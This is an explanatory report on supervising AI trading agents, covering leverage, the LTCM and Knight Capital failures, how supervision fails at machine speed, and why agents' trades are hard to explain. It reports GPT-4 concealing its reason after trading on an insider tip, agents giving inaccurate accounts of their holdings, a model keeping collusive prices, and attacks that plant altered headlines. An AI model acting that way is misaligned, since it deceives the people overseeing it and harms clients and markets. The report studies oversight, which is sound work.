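The t-test does not detect this. Suppose returns in the good months vary around the 1% gain with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A two-year record with no bad months then typically shows a Sharpe ratio of about 1.7 and a t-statistic of about 2.4, well above the threshold. The test assumes that the record is a fair sample of the strategy's returns, but this record contains only good months.

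Selling insurance against market crashes brings in small, steady payments until a crash forces the seller to pay out. A trading system could learn a similar strategy without anyone intending it. If its reward is return divided by volatility, and its training data contain no crash, collecting steady payments will score very well.

The manager's pay may not discourage it either. Hedge funds usually charge about 2% of assets and 20% of profits each year, judging by a Bloomberg report that described new AI funds charging 1% and 10% as half the usual rate. On those terms, the manager of the strategy above would collect $1.8 million from the $9 million profit, plus a fee that grows with the capital. Clients bear the $96 million loss, although the manager may lose their job and any money they had in the fund.

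### Size, crowding and leverage

Price impact limits how far even a strategy with a real edge can grow, and the square-root law gives a rough idea of where it should stop. Suppose an asset trades $1 billion a day with 2% daily volatility, the constant c is 0.7, and the strategy expects to gain 0.30% on each trade before price impact. Treating the whole impact as a cost gives these results:

| Order size | Price impact | Gain after impact | Profit per trade |
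|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.014% | 0.286% | $286 |
| $10 million | 0.14% | 0.16% | $16,000 |
| $20 million | 0.20% | 0.10% | $20,400 |
| $40 million | 0.28% | 0.02% | $8,000 |
| $50 million | 0.31% | −0.01% | −$6,500 |

Profit peaks at about $20 million an order, where price impact takes two-thirds of the expected gain. Raising the order size from $10 million to $20 million doubles the money at risk but adds only 28% to the profit. At $50 million the strategy loses money. A pilot with $100,000 orders would keep nearly all of its expected gain because its price impact would be so small, so the firm would learn almost nothing about this limit.

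Rivals also shrink the margin by copying profitable strategies. On the Atlanta Fed panel, Kedrosky described a simple strategy in prediction markets, where people can bet on which words an official will say at a press conference. Gamblers overestimate the chance that the official will say words they have heard of, so betting "no" on every word made money. About two hours after the *Wall Street Journal* published an article about the strategy, many newly written trading programs were using it and the profit was gone. Prediction markets are small, and a good strategy in government bonds would probably last longer, but copying would reduce its profit too.

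A firm with falling returns can accept them, manage less money, or borrow. Bridgewater's chief executive, Nir Bar Dea, shrank the firm's main fund, Pure Alpha, by restricting new money and returning some assets to clients. He expected a smaller fund to earn more on each dollar. Sen reports that the fund gained 34% in 2025.

Hall fears that firms will borrow. He argued that as capital flows into a strategy, they need more leverage to sustain their performance. Suppose a strategy earns 1% a year on each dollar of positions, after borrowing costs. A fund with positions worth ten times its capital earns 10%. If competition halves the margin to 0.5%, the fund needs positions worth twenty times its capital to earn the same 10%, and a 3% fall in their value wipes out 60% of its capital instead of 30%. Clients who see only the 10% return would not notice the added risk.

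Borrowing can help a firm whose returns have fallen because other people put money into the same trades, at least until everyone else borrows as well. It does not help if the firm's own orders reduced its returns, since bigger orders would worsen the price it gets.

### Long-Term Capital Management

Hall compared a market dominated by agents like Val to the one he joined in the mid-1990s, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was at its height. John Meriwether, a former vice chairman of the investment bank Salomon Brothers, founded LTCM in 1994 with a team that included two Nobel laureates. The fund mostly bet that price gaps between similar securities would narrow. It returned 20% in 1994, 43% in 1995, 41% in 1996 and 17% in 1997, according to Fleming and Liu's *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*.

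If cash earned about 5% a year, those four returns give a Sharpe ratio of about 1.8 and a t-statistic of about 3.7. An estimate from four data points is crude, but LTCM would have passed the test easily a few months before it collapsed.

LTCM earned little on each trade, so it borrowed heavily. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999) reports that, as returns fell, LTCM gave about $2.7 billion back to its investors at the end of 1997 but kept its positions at about the same size. The payout cut its capital by 36% to $4.8 billion, which by itself raised its leverage by more than half. LTCM then had about $30 of debt for every dollar of capital.

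In August 1998 Russia devalued its currency and stopped paying its debts. Investors fled to the safest assets, and the gaps that LTCM had bet on widened instead of narrowing. The fund lost $1.8 billion that month, or 44% of its value. It was left with $2.3 billion of capital and more than $125 billion of assets, about $54 of assets for every dollar of capital. In September, after talks at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 14 banks and brokerage firms put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund. LTCM had estimated that its top 17 trading partners could lose between $3 billion and $5 billion if it defaulted.

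The Working Group found that LTCM's lenders and investors accepted very little disclosure, partly because the fund's results were so good and its founders so eminent. That left the managers as the only real limit on the fund's size, and their own returns and fees gave them a reason to add leverage.

Competing banks and funds saw LTCM's success and rushed to hire mathematicians. Hall, a physicist with no experience in finance, thinks this is probably why he got a job as a trader. A senior trader told him, only half joking, "The more you do, the more you make."

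People made all of these decisions, so good results can lead firms to loosen the checks on a trader even without AI. It is harder to say whether AI makes the problem worse. An agent's code can limit its leverage, a constraint LTCM's partners did not have. But people at the firm can change that code, and two years of profits can persuade them to loosen the limits.

### Fewer approvals

A firm adds capital deliberately, but it can lose control over approvals without deciding to. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for Britain's FCA, warns that oversight weakens when reviewers have too much to check, lack the right information, or rely too readily on the system's output, a tendency called *automation bias*. These reviewers still click "approve", so the firm's approval records don't show the change.

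On the Atlanta Fed panel, the economist Robin Lumsdaine said academic research finds that people trust algorithms "more blindly and completely" than they trust other people. They also extend that trust to new tasks. People who get a good answer from an AI tool on something easy to check will soon upload their portfolios, though they wouldn't ask a stranger for directions and then for investment advice. A trading firm would be doing the equivalent if it let an agent trade emerging-market bonds because the agent had done well in large US stocks.

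Another panellist, the finance professor Thierry Foucault, worried that analysts who see an AI forecast may stop putting effort into their own. He cited an experiment in which students relied too much on ChatGPT, but treated the effect on analysts as an open question. If he is right, a desk can lose its independent judgement while it still has all its analysts.

A firm cannot learn from a pilot of a few thousand orders whether human approvals are worth their cost, because the answer can depend on mistakes that are unlikely to occur in so few orders. If a review takes two minutes and one order in 1,000 contains a mistake, reviewers spend 33 hours for each mistake they catch. Most mistakes lose little money, so dropping approvals can look sensible. But if one order in 100,000 would lose $50 million, a reviewer who reliably caught it would be worth $500 for every order checked. A person who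 has approved 99,999 harmless orders, however, is unlikely to be paying close attention to the next one.

People can also trust machines too little. Granger, at Man Group, pointed to research on *algorithm aversion*, in which people preferred human judgement even when the computer did better. Lumsdaine said that after an error, people drop an algorithm faster than they would drop a person. This should end some pilots early and slow escalation, but it also means that the agents given larger mandates are those that have not yet made a visible mistake, including any strategy whose losses are still to come.

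None of this research covered trading desks, where people lose money for being wrong and may check more carefully than students do.

### What holds escalation back

Trading firms have long dealt with overconfidence by taking capital away from traders who lose money. A *drawdown* is the fall in an account's value from its highest point, and a drawdown rule cuts the mandate when that fall reaches a set size. This works well against a strategy that slowly stops working, especially if the firm also raises the mandate only in stages. A strategy that loses 2% a month hits a 10% limit in the sixth month, after a total loss of about 11%.

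If the strategy that loses 60% in a bad month does so gradually over three weeks, with buyers throughout, a 10% loss limit could hold the loss on $160 million to not much more than $16 million. If the price jumps overnight, the limit takes effect too late. LTCM's managers valued their positions every day and knew about the trouble long before the money ran out, but they could not sell such large positions without making their losses worse.

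Firms have also been slower to hand over capital than Hall's process would suggest. Man kept its system in testing for far longer than usual, and only a tiny minority of British firms have broadly autonomous agents. Firms commonly pass machine-learned signals to simpler programs, which Hall considered less dangerous than letting the network trade.

Bridgewater's AI fund seems to be an exception to the idea that capital keeps flowing to whatever performs well. Sen put the fund at $5 billion at the end of 2025. Six months later it managed about $4.5 billion, although it had gained 8.1% in between. Unless the earlier figure was rounded up considerably, clients or the firm withdrew money during a profitable half-year. The firm's main fund, Pure Alpha, gained the same 8.1% in those six months. By late September the AI fund was up 16.4% for the year, while Pure Alpha gained 18.4% over the first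 nine months, according to Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater’s Pure Alpha up 18.4% YTD as macro strategy rebounds* (2026). Nine months of results from one fund are weak evidence, but they are roughly what one would expect if the AI had no lasting advantage over the firm's human managers.

There is a theoretical argument that the best humans will keep an edge. Dou, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Trading*, presented a model at a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation. Traders in the model buy and sell one asset over many rounds, and each earns

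(v − p)x − (γ/2)x²

where v is what the asset turns out to be worth, p is its price, x is the amount the trader buys and γ sets a trading cost that grows with size. Each human trader gets a private, imperfect signal of v. The AI traders get no signal and learn by trial and error how to respond to the price. They start with different settings but all converge on the same rule: work out what the price implies about the asset's value, and trade in proportion to the gap between the two.

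The most sophisticated humans always earn more than the AI in this model. They combine their own signals with what they infer from the price, and they limit their trades so that the AI learns less from them. Naive humans, who ignore the information in the price, also beat the AI when there is a lot of random trading, because the price then carries too little information for the AI to learn from. When there is little random trading, the AI beats naive humans only if their signals are of middling quality, because humans with excellent signals do not need the price, and the price contains little information when signals are very poor.

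This result depends partly on the assumption that only people have private information. An LLM agent inside a large firm could get private information by reading the firm's own research and client messages. Trading desks also employ less sophisticated traders, so a firm could still profit from replacing most of its staff.

In the model, each AI trader's profit also falls towards zero as more of them adopt the same learned rule, and this result depends less on who holds the information. A firm that tries an agent while few competitors have one may therefore see the best returns the strategy will ever produce, and base the agent's mandate on them.

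## When trading becomes too fast for people to supervise

A firm that gives an agent a larger mandate usually plans to have someone supervise it. That person might approve each trade, follow the trading live, or step in when something goes wrong. Each of these methods stops working at a different trading speed.

### From microseconds to a year

At Eurex, the fastest firms' orders arrive about 2.8 microseconds after the market data that prompted them leaves the exchange. Deutsche Börse says its network accounts for at least 2,787 nanoseconds of that time. In the busiest products, around ten firms take less than 2,830 nanoseconds in total, so the firms' own systems add less than 43 nanoseconds. During a burst of orders, the matching engine starts processing about 300 requests per millisecond. In 2018, before later upgrades, Deutsche Börse reported a median response time of 52 microseconds per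 request.

People are much slower than trading algorithms. In many activities, nobody can notice a signal and physically react in much less than a second. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate, according to research cited in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012).

Those times are for familiar signals, and an unfamiliar problem can take far longer. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes a broker whose staff needed 45 minutes to stop a fault they did not understand. Committees can act only when they meet, and formal reviews happen even less often. The rule that Knight broke requires brokers to review their trading controls at least once a year.

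Language models fall in the middle of the range. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that models with 7 to 14 billion parameters took 0.4 to 1.3 seconds per trading decision.

| What happens | Time |
|---|---|
| The fastest firms react to market data | 2.8 microseconds |
| Eurex's engine goes from one request to the next in a burst | 3.3 microseconds |
| Eurex answers a request (2018) | 52 microseconds |
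| A fairly small language model makes a trading decision | 0.4 to 1.3 seconds |
| An expert recognises a familiar danger | 0.65 seconds |
| A person notices a signal and reacts | About 1 second |
| TradingAgents makes a decision | Over 4 minutes |
| Knight's staff stop an unfamiliar fault | 45 minutes |
| A broker reviews its controls, at the legal minimum | 1 year |

Approval of each trade is the first kind of supervision to fail. A person cannot approve a trade that has to happen within a second, and even when a trade can wait, the price may move during the review. Suppose a review takes two minutes and the stock has a daily volatility of 2%. Typical price moves grow with the square root of time, so over two minutes of a 390-minute trading day the price moves by about 2% × √(2/390), or 0.14%. If a strategy has an expected gain of 0.15% per trade, the price would often move by nearly that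 much before anyone clicked "approve". The same delay would matter little to a fund that holds shares for months.

A supervisor can still monitor trading live when individual trades go by too fast to read, by following the total position or the running loss. Live monitoring fails for anything that starts and finishes within about a second, which the supervisor can only study afterwards.

Whether someone can still step in usefully depends on money as well as time:

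loss before a stop = loss per minute × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

If these steps take ten minutes in total, an agent losing $1,000 a minute costs its owner $10,000, and one losing $1 million a minute costs $10 million. A firm that can survive a $5 million loss can rely on a ten-minute response only while losses stay below $500,000 a minute. The formula assumes a steady rate, so it usually understates the loss from a growing position, which loses money faster as time passes.

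### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router SMARS split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on SMARS so that customers could use a New York Stock Exchange retail-order program that was due to start on 1 August.

The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted executed shares and stopped Power Peg at the right point, and nobody retested the function. In 2012 a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the missing code.

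When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer tracked how much it had traded. While processing 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. After 45 minutes, Knight had bought $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short (sold without owning) another $3.15 billion. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

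Knight lost over $460 million on these positions. The Future of Life Institute's *The Financial World of AI* puts the loss at $440 million, nearly four times the firm's 2011 profit.

Starting at 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff had about twice as long to act on this warning as the incident itself lasted. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

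Senior employees at Knight saw a large position building up in an internal account at the open, and staff spent most of the 45 minutes trying to find and fix the problem. The cause was hard to trace because the account mixed positions from several sources. The monitoring tool lagged when trading was heavy and did not display the limits that staff were supposed to enforce. Knight also had no procedure for when engineers should disconnect a faulty system. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers started making the same error as the eighth.

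The fault cost Knight an average of $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, a five-minute response would have cost about $51 million. These figures are rough because the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight closed its positions.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. Growing at their average rate, the unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second. One trading group elsewhere in the firm had strategies that shut down automatically at their loss limits.

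Knight had missed an earlier chance to look for such gaps. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on leftover test data. It fixed that system without checking whether others could also send bad orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the 2012 case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule on brokers' access to markets.

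Power Peg was conventional software that people had left in place and broken, and no AI was involved. But an AI agent can send orders just as fast through the same sort of router, and its supervisors can also overlook warnings or make a hurried repair that spreads the fault.

The computer scientist Michael Wellman argues in the Future of Life Institute's article that trading agents are hard to control because they are fast, easy to copy, independent and adaptable. Knight's router was also fast and easy to copy. Independence and adaptability would probably make supervisors take longer to decide. Knight could have caught its fault by comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. An agent that chooses its own trades has no customer orders to compare them with, so a supervisor who sees an unexpected $50 million position must first work out whether the agent has malfunctioned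 or found an opportunity. The Dutch market regulator, the AFM, warns in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) that models that keep learning are stretching traditional oversight.

### Price spikes shorter than a second

Some market events are over before a supervisor could even look at a screen. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, published the best-known study of them, a later version of their 2012 paper. In the earlier version, they searched stock prices from 2006 to 2011, recorded to the millisecond, for moves that met three conditions:

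- the price ticked in the same direction at least ten times in a row;
- it moved by more than 0.8%;
- the whole move took less than 1.5 seconds.

They found 18,520 such crashes and spikes, an average of at least 12 per trading day across the market. Events lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those lasting 900 to 1,000.

The sizes of events longer than a second fitted a power law, a pattern in which large moves are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. When Johnson and colleagues included shorter events, the fit broke down, at around 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. They concluded that people drop out of the market at these speeds, leaving only programs to trade. Fast programs have to be simple, so many of them use the same few strategies. In the researchers' model, price swings then grow in proportion to the number of traders, whereas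 they grow roughly with the square root of that number when strategies are more varied. Ten times as many traders would make the swings ten times as large with shared strategies, compared with about three times as large with varied ones.

Later researchers have mostly disputed this explanation. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, examined 5,140 of these events from four volatile months and traced 68% to *intermarket sweep orders*. A trader uses such an order to trade immediately on a chosen exchange without searching for better prices elsewhere. US rules protected only the best price on each exchange, so a large sweep could keep trading at worsening prices on one exchange while better prices remained deeper in other exchanges' order books. When Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds in October 2008, 57 of the 58 trades were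 sweeps.

*Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2017) counted 5,529 mini flash crashes in large US stocks in 2007 and 2008. In about 60% of them, a single market order moved the best price by at least 0.5%, and a person could have sent that order. But the data recorded times only to the nearest second, which is crude for events this short.

More precise data also point to thin order books. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) found 526 events in 100 heavily traded stocks in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The increase is partly due to one day in January 2021, when American Airlines shares had 444 events during a short squeeze, as investors who had bet against the stock rushed to buy it back. Without those events, the number still nearly doubled. Most events came shortly after the market opened or closed, when fewer orders are waiting.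 Spreads had usually widened before the price jumped.

The critics have good evidence about what causes these spikes, so the 2013 study only weakly supports the idea that most of them come from machines reacting to one another. Its point about human response holds whatever the cause, since nobody can intervene in a crash that lasts 400 milliseconds. Many of the spikes did little harm. In Braun and colleagues' data, the price had almost fully recovered after a single trade in about a quarter of cases, but in roughly 30% it had recovered less than a fifth of its move even after many more trades.

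### More decisions than anyone can read

An agent can also make too many decisions for its supervisor to keep up with, even if each one takes a while. The records from DXRG's run of 3,505 agents show the whole workload. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (T.J., 2026) reports that the agents took about 300,000 actions on the blockchain in 21 days. Their 7.5 million model calls used roughly 70 billion *tokens*, the word fragments that language models read and write.

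A reviewer who spends two minutes on each item can check 210 items in a seven-hour day. Reading everything behind a decision would take about half an hour, since the average call used about 9,300 tokens, or very roughly 7,000 words.

| What the firm reviews | Items per day | Reviewers needed each day |
|---|---|---|
| Every action, for two minutes | 14,300 | 68 |
| Every action, with all the text behind it | 14,300 | About 1,000 |
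| Every model call, for two minutes | 357,000 | 1,700 |

The last row includes decisions to do nothing, which also matter, because failing to sell can cost as much as a bad purchase.

The average action was worth only about $67. If a reviewer costs $30 an hour, a two-minute check costs $1, or 1.5% of the trade, which is more than most strategies are likely to earn on it. One person could still manage to supervise one agent, because the average agent acted about four times a day and would need only eight minutes of checking, though some of those checks would come in the middle of the night.

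A firm could check a random sample instead. One reviewer could cover about 1.5% of the fleet's daily actions, which is useful for estimating how often the agents make errors, but about 98.5% of faulty actions would still go through. Even a brief look at every trade would be impractical in a case like Knight's, because spending one second on each of its 4 million trades would take a reviewer 159 working days.

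Reviewers may do better to look at what the agents have in common. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) follows up the DXRG run and adds a second fleet, which traded mostly with simulated money from June to August 2026. It concludes that the software around the model, including prompt templates, user settings and order handling, determines how the agents behave. Checking a shared template could therefore cover thousands of agents, but a mistake in the template could affect all of them at once.

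### How a slow agent gets ahead

Each DXRG agent made a call only about once every 14 minutes, but together they made about four calls a second, too many for one person to follow.

A single slow agent can also cause trouble if it trades outside its supervisor's working hours. Crypto markets never close, so a person who works 40 hours a week is away for 76% of trading hours. If an agent starts losing $500 an hour at 6 p.m. on Friday and its owner next checks it at 9 a.m. on Monday, the loss is $31,500. Nearly all of the delay is the time it takes the owner to notice, so a faster way to stop the agent would barely reduce the loss.

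An agent can also control fast code, as in the hybrid designs that Xia and colleagues describe. If the agent checks the code every four minutes and the code makes 1,000 decisions a second, it makes 240,000 decisions between checks. The agent is then a slow supervisor itself, and the person watching it is even further from the trades.

An AI trading agent may also be slow to stop. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for LLM trading agents and found none that described a way to interrupt trading without waiting for the language model. At Knight Capital's average rate of loss, a four-minute wait would cost $41 million.

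Firms also have a reason to cut delays, including human approval. In the simulated trading test by Kang and colleagues, compressing the 14-billion-parameter model nearly halved its decision time and raised its daily return from 17% to 27%. A 7-billion-parameter model was faster still but lost money because its decisions were worse. The test used one day of prices for two stocks and gave faster agents better prices by design, so the size of these gains means little. But even a one-second approval step would have made the best version slower than the uncompressed model.

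### High-frequency trading without approvals

High-frequency firms have traded for years without anyone approving individual orders, and markets have mostly worked well. Henrichs and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms handled 92% of US share trading in 2019. Spreads in US shares narrowed as automated trading grew, helped also by a switch to one-cent price steps in 2001, and this made trading cheaper for ordinary investors. Even in its order against Knight, the SEC credited automated trading with faster execution and some lower costs.

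Aquilina and colleagues studied the race for speed on the London Stock Exchange and estimated that ending it would make trading about 17% cheaper. This is a reason to change how exchanges handle orders, but it doesn't follow that people should be put back in charge of each one.

This record is much better evidence than a good year from a single agent, because it covers many firms and includes both the 2008 financial crisis and the 2010 flash crash. The record makes it hard to defend a rule that people must approve every trade, and such a rule would end most modern market making.

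The record is less reassuring about agents with broad mandates. A high-frequency program usually does one narrow job, such as posting a bid and an ask in the same few stocks, so its owner can test it thoroughly and set tight limits. Many such programs aim to end the day holding almost nothing, so a large position is a clear sign of trouble. An LLM agent allowed to buy any stock for any reason could hold the same position on purpose. A firm can still cap the agent's positions and losses automatically, at any speed, but to judge whether the trades within those caps make sense, someone has to understand why the agent made them.

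## Why an agent's trades are hard to explain

A supervisor who finds that an agent has bought $50 million of one stock may have four questions, each hard to answer for a different reason: what in the data led to the purchase, whether the agent's stated reason is the real one, which part of the system made the decision, and whether agents at other firms are buying too.

| What the supervisor cannot see | What they need to know | What the firm can recover |
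|---|---|---|
| The rule inside a learned policy | Which inputs moved this order, and what change would have reversed it | How the output responds when someone changes the inputs |
| The cause behind a written rationale | Whether the agent would have traded without the stated reason | Whether the rationale fits the records, and what the agent does on a rerun without that reason |
| The path through several agents and tools | Which component introduced an error, and which other trades it affected | Whatever messages, memory changes and tool calls the system logged |
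| Other firms' agents | Whether they hold, or are about to sell, the same position | Almost nothing from its own logs |

### A panda, a gibbon and a sell order

A learned policy may consist of millions of numbers, none of which means anything on its own. To show what can go wrong, Hall used a 2014 example from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who changed the pixels in a photograph of a panda by amounts too small for a person to notice. A neural network then labelled the panda a gibbon. The network was so confident that, according to Hall, it would have picked the altered panda over any real photograph of a gibbon.

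Hall asked whether a tiny change in market prices could flip a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell" in the same way. Anyone can look at the photograph and see a panda, but a supervisor can't check a pattern of prices just by looking at it. The flip might be an error, or the network might have found something real that is too obscure for people to recognise. If the supervisor overrode every surprising signal, the firm would lose much of the benefit it wanted from the network.

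Small changes to many inputs can add up to reverse a trade. Suppose a signal is a weighted sum of 10,000 independent inputs, each measured in units of its usual variation, with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. The sum is typically about 1 in size, positive or negative. If every input shifts by 0.02 in whichever direction lowers the sum, the total falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, which turns a "buy" of +1 into a "sell" of −1. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, moving the sum by only about 0.02. The reversal in this example would therefore require an attacker, though real networks are not simple sums and can have less predictable weak points.

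Tampering with the text an agent reads costs far less than moving thousands of prices at once. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on LLM trading agents, describes an experiment in which researchers altered headlines on a single day, using hidden text and substitute letters that look the same to a human reader. Annual returns fell by 3.7 percentage points on average, and by as much as 17.7.

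People often try to explain a network's output with *Shapley values*, a method from game theory that divides the output among the inputs. It credits each input with the average amount it adds across every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose a model buys 20 shares on rising prices alone, 30 on good news alone and 100 on both. Rising prices add 20 shares if they come first and 70 if they come second, so they are credited with the average, 45, and good news with the other 55.

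Another model might always buy 45 shares for rising prices and 55 for good news. Its 100-share order would get the same explanation as the first model's. But without the good news, the first model would buy 20 shares and the second would buy 45. Hall noted more generally that one simplified interpretation can fit several models that differ in subtle ways. He thought a manager who chooses the complex model should answer for any harm those differences cause.

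### Explaining one decision

Describing how a system usually behaves is easier than explaining one of its decisions. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) asked four GPT models to recommend a portfolio for each of 1,000 invented clients, based on the client's profile. They fitted simple statistical models that predicted the portfolios from the profiles. For most of the GPT models, the client's self-reported tolerance for risk carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, far more than age, income or time horizon. GPT-5.4 used the information more evenly. Someone reading a few of these recommendations could easily miss the pattern, because each one can sound tailored to its client.

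The simple model accounted for 88% of the variation between clients in GPT-4o's allocations to shares. Its typical error is still about a third as large as the overall spread (√0.12 ≈ 0.35). If allocations have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the simple model is off by about 7 points for a typical client and does not explain the difference. A supervisor investigating a strange trade is usually dealing with a case that the simple model predicts poorly.

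To explain a single decision, someone has to find out what the agent would have done if one fact had been different. With an LLM agent, a firm can try changing that fact and rerunning the decision, but the agent may decide differently even when nothing has changed. Ren and colleagues cite a study with more than 4,700 reruns of financial tasks, in which frontier models repeated their decisions on identical inputs 50% to 96% of the time.

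A single rerun without a certain headline is weak evidence of whether the headline caused a trade, because an agent can decide differently each time it runs. If the agent buys in 70 of 100 reruns with the headline and in 20 of 100 without it, about 50 of the 70 purchases depended on the headline. The original purchase probably did too, but the firm cannot be sure.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

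An LLM agent can write a reason for every trade, but that reason is more text from the same model and may not describe what produced the order. These reasons make the agent look easier to supervise than Hall's network, but it may not be. An agent may also conceal its reason, as GPT-4 did in a simulation after trading on an insider tip.

In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could explain their own predictions from financial data. Four models predicted which companies would go bankrupt, which borrowers would repay their loans and which finance workers' licences would lapse. The models also judged whether each input, such as a company's profit, raised, lowered or did not affect the prediction. On average, these judgements matched the input's measured influence 25% to 57% of the time, depending on the model and the prompt,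 compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers suspect that the models relied on what an input's name suggests. All four models were small and predicted only modestly better than chance at best, so larger models may well do better.

Results for larger models vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports how often a written reasoning step was necessary to the answer, across 16 frontier models on general tasks. The figure was below 18% for most general-purpose models, but 74% to 88% on five of six tasks for OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. An unnecessary step reveals little about how the model reached its answer, though it is not always misleading, since a model may know the answer to an easy question without working through it.

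*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared models' reasoning with their behaviour over 300 rounds of simulated competition between two sellers. The researchers extracted each model's claims about cause and effect, such as a rival's price influencing its own, and checked them against the influences they could detect in the sales and price data. GPT-5 scored 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5 still kept its prices above the competitive level, so accurate reasoning did not guarantee good conduct.

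A more modest check compares an agent's report with the records. In *AStockArena*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models simulated accounts to trade ten Chinese stocks from March to June 2026. They checked each report against the orders, the account and the news available at the time, and counted a gap when a check failed or could not be settled from the records. They found at least one gap at 73% of the 1,070 points where a model traded.

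Most gaps concerned evidence. A model might cite a company's revenue growth but leave out large losses reported in the same document. Some models also got basic facts wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 had gaps in its statements about its own holdings, profits or cash at 49% of its trading points. GPT-6 Sol, a newer model tested separately, had no gaps in its orders or account statements, but had evidence gaps at 43% of its trading points. Newer models may therefore report their actions quite reliably but still give poor reasons for them.

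It is less clear that trading for poor reasons lowers returns. When Liu and colleagues removed the trades with evidence gaps, the average return of the 12 models that traded rose by 8.9 percentage points. Removing the same number of trades at random raised it by 5.3 points, and the difference between the two gains could be due to chance.

An agent can also give a sound reason for every trade and still build an unsound portfolio. Xue's *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) describes a model that strongly favoured pairs of shares that tend to move together, and that discussed each company by name in its reasons. A reviewer who checked those reasons one at a time could approve them all and miss that the agent had made nearly the same bet twice.

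### Following a bad trade through the logs

The cause of a trade is harder to trace when one agent reads the news, another forms a view, a third sets the size, and ordinary code sends the order. Ren and colleagues cite a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents on general tasks. The best method identified the agent responsible for the failure in 53.5% of cases, but the step that caused it in only 14.2%.

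A survey of research on trading agents, including benchmarks, market simulations and work on governance, examined what each study recorded. Under the survey's criteria, reconstructing a decision requires five records: time-stamped inputs, stated reasoning, the link between an order and its intent, the model's version and settings, and any human intervention. The most complete study kept three. One person classified the studies, often from summaries, so these results are provisional. Trading firms' private logs may be more complete than those of research systems.

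Ren and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented trade in Nvidia shares. On day 1, an altered headline, "NVDA upgraded", reaches an agent's news feed, and the agent stores the belief that Nvidia's outlook is positive. It buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and orders another 1,000 on day 5. On day 9 the position is losing money, and a reviewer starts tracing back what led to it. The last column of the table ranks ten types of record by how often the studies kept them, where 1 is the most common.

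| What the reviewer checks | What a complete log shows | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Shares held | The broker has 2,800, but the agent believes it has 3,000 because part of the second order never filled | 9 |
| Approval | The desk head approved the day 5 order | 8 |
| Intent | The order rested on the stored belief and passed a check against a 3,000-share limit | 7 |
| Stated reason | "Upgrade signals upside", with 90% confidence | 1 |
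| Memory | The agent stored the belief on day 1 and used it on days 3 and 5 | 6 |
| Source | The headline does not appear in the news provider's own feed | 2 |
| Replay | How often the agent makes the same purchase with and without the headline | 10 |

If the firm kept only the two most common records, the reviewer would have the headline and the stated reason but not the memory entry that connects them. The reviewer could not show that the same false belief led to both purchases but not to a bond trade on day 4. The belief would also remain in the agent's memory, where it could lead to a third purchase.

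With a complete log, the reviewer could find the false headline, delete the belief and correct the share count. Replaying the day 5 decision would still require the same model, which an outside vendor may have changed since. The AFM warns that a firm may be unable to reconstruct its trades if its vendors don't provide adequate logs and version control. Even a successful replay would show that the headline led to the purchase but not why the model responded to one upgrade by buying another 1,000 shares, because that depends on the model's internal workings.

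This review began only because the trade lost money. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment on trading teams in which the median loss from a successful attack was zero. A firm that investigates only losses would therefore miss many corrupted decisions.

A firm could use another language model to read the logs, but the AFM warns that these models can fill gaps in the data with plausible but made-up details. Ren and colleagues propose letting a model draft findings only from records it cannot alter, with a person checking the records before signing off.

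### What no single firm can see

Suppose agents at ten other firms read the same headline and each bought 2,800 Nvidia shares. Each of the 11 firms could fully reconstruct its own trades but would not know that together they held 30,800 shares and might all sell when the headline proved false. An authority with every firm's trading records could add up the positions, but it could not tell from those records that the agents had read the same headline or whether they used the same model.

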